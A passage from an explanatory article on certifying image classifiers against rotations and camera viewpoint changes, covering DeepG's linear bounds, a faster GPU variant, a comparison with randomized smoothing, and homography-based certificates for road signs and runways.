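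aθ + b − δ ≤ p(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′ + δ′

a, b, a′ and b′ define the two lines, and δ and δ′ are the margins. Another program carries these limits through the network, layer by layer, to get a lowest and highest possible score for each label. If the right label's lowest score exceeds every other label's highest score, the whole interval is safe. The program then repeats this for the next interval.

Shorter intervals give tighter limits. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for rotations up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 86 percent of MNIST digits with intervals of 6 degrees and 98 percent with intervals of 1 degree. The network classified 98 percent of the unturned digits correctly, so the proof succeeded for every digit it classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, with rotations up to 10 degrees, DeepG certified 65 percent of pictures, while the network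 classified 74 percent of the unturned pictures correctly.

DeepG took about 40 minutes per picture on CIFAR-10. Cohen and colleagues replaced its repeated searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once, and cut the time to under 8 seconds with the same certified accuracy. Part of the speed-up comes from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. The faster version also certified 18 percent of pictures from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for rotations up to 5 degrees, using a network not specially trained for rotation. Each of these tests used only 100 pictures.

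DeepG's guarantee is certain, while TSS's holds with very high probability, but DeepG's is harder to extend to wide ranges of transformations. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepG certified 62.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images for rotations up to 10 degrees and 10.6 percent for rotations up to 30 degrees. TSS certified 70.6 and 63.6 percent for the same ranges. The two methods used differently trained classifiers, so the gap isn't due to the proofs alone.

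### Certificates for a moving camera

Recent work extends the pixel method from turning a photograph to turning the camera. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, use the geometry of the lens to work out where each pixel comes from. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance u from the centre of the new picture comes from this position in the old one:

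u₀ = f · (f sin ψ + u cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − u sin ψ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 700 and a turn of 5 degrees, the pixel at the centre comes from 61 pixels away, while one at u = 300 comes from 75 pixels away. The picture stretches towards one side, which no combination of in-plane rotation and shifting can reproduce.

This formula works for any scene, because a camera that only turns on the spot sees the same surfaces. If the camera also moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones and may hide them. Durand and colleagues therefore limit the method to flat, unobstructed surfaces, such as road signs and runways. They found that standard test networks were systematically vulnerable to these changes, and also examined a classifier that judges whether a runway is visible.

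In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) apply randomized smoothing to the viewpoint from which a solid object is seen. Their method renders the object from random viewpoints around the given one, so it needs a 3D representation built from many photographs. A classifier that receives one photograph of an unfamiliar truck has no such representation and can't use the method.
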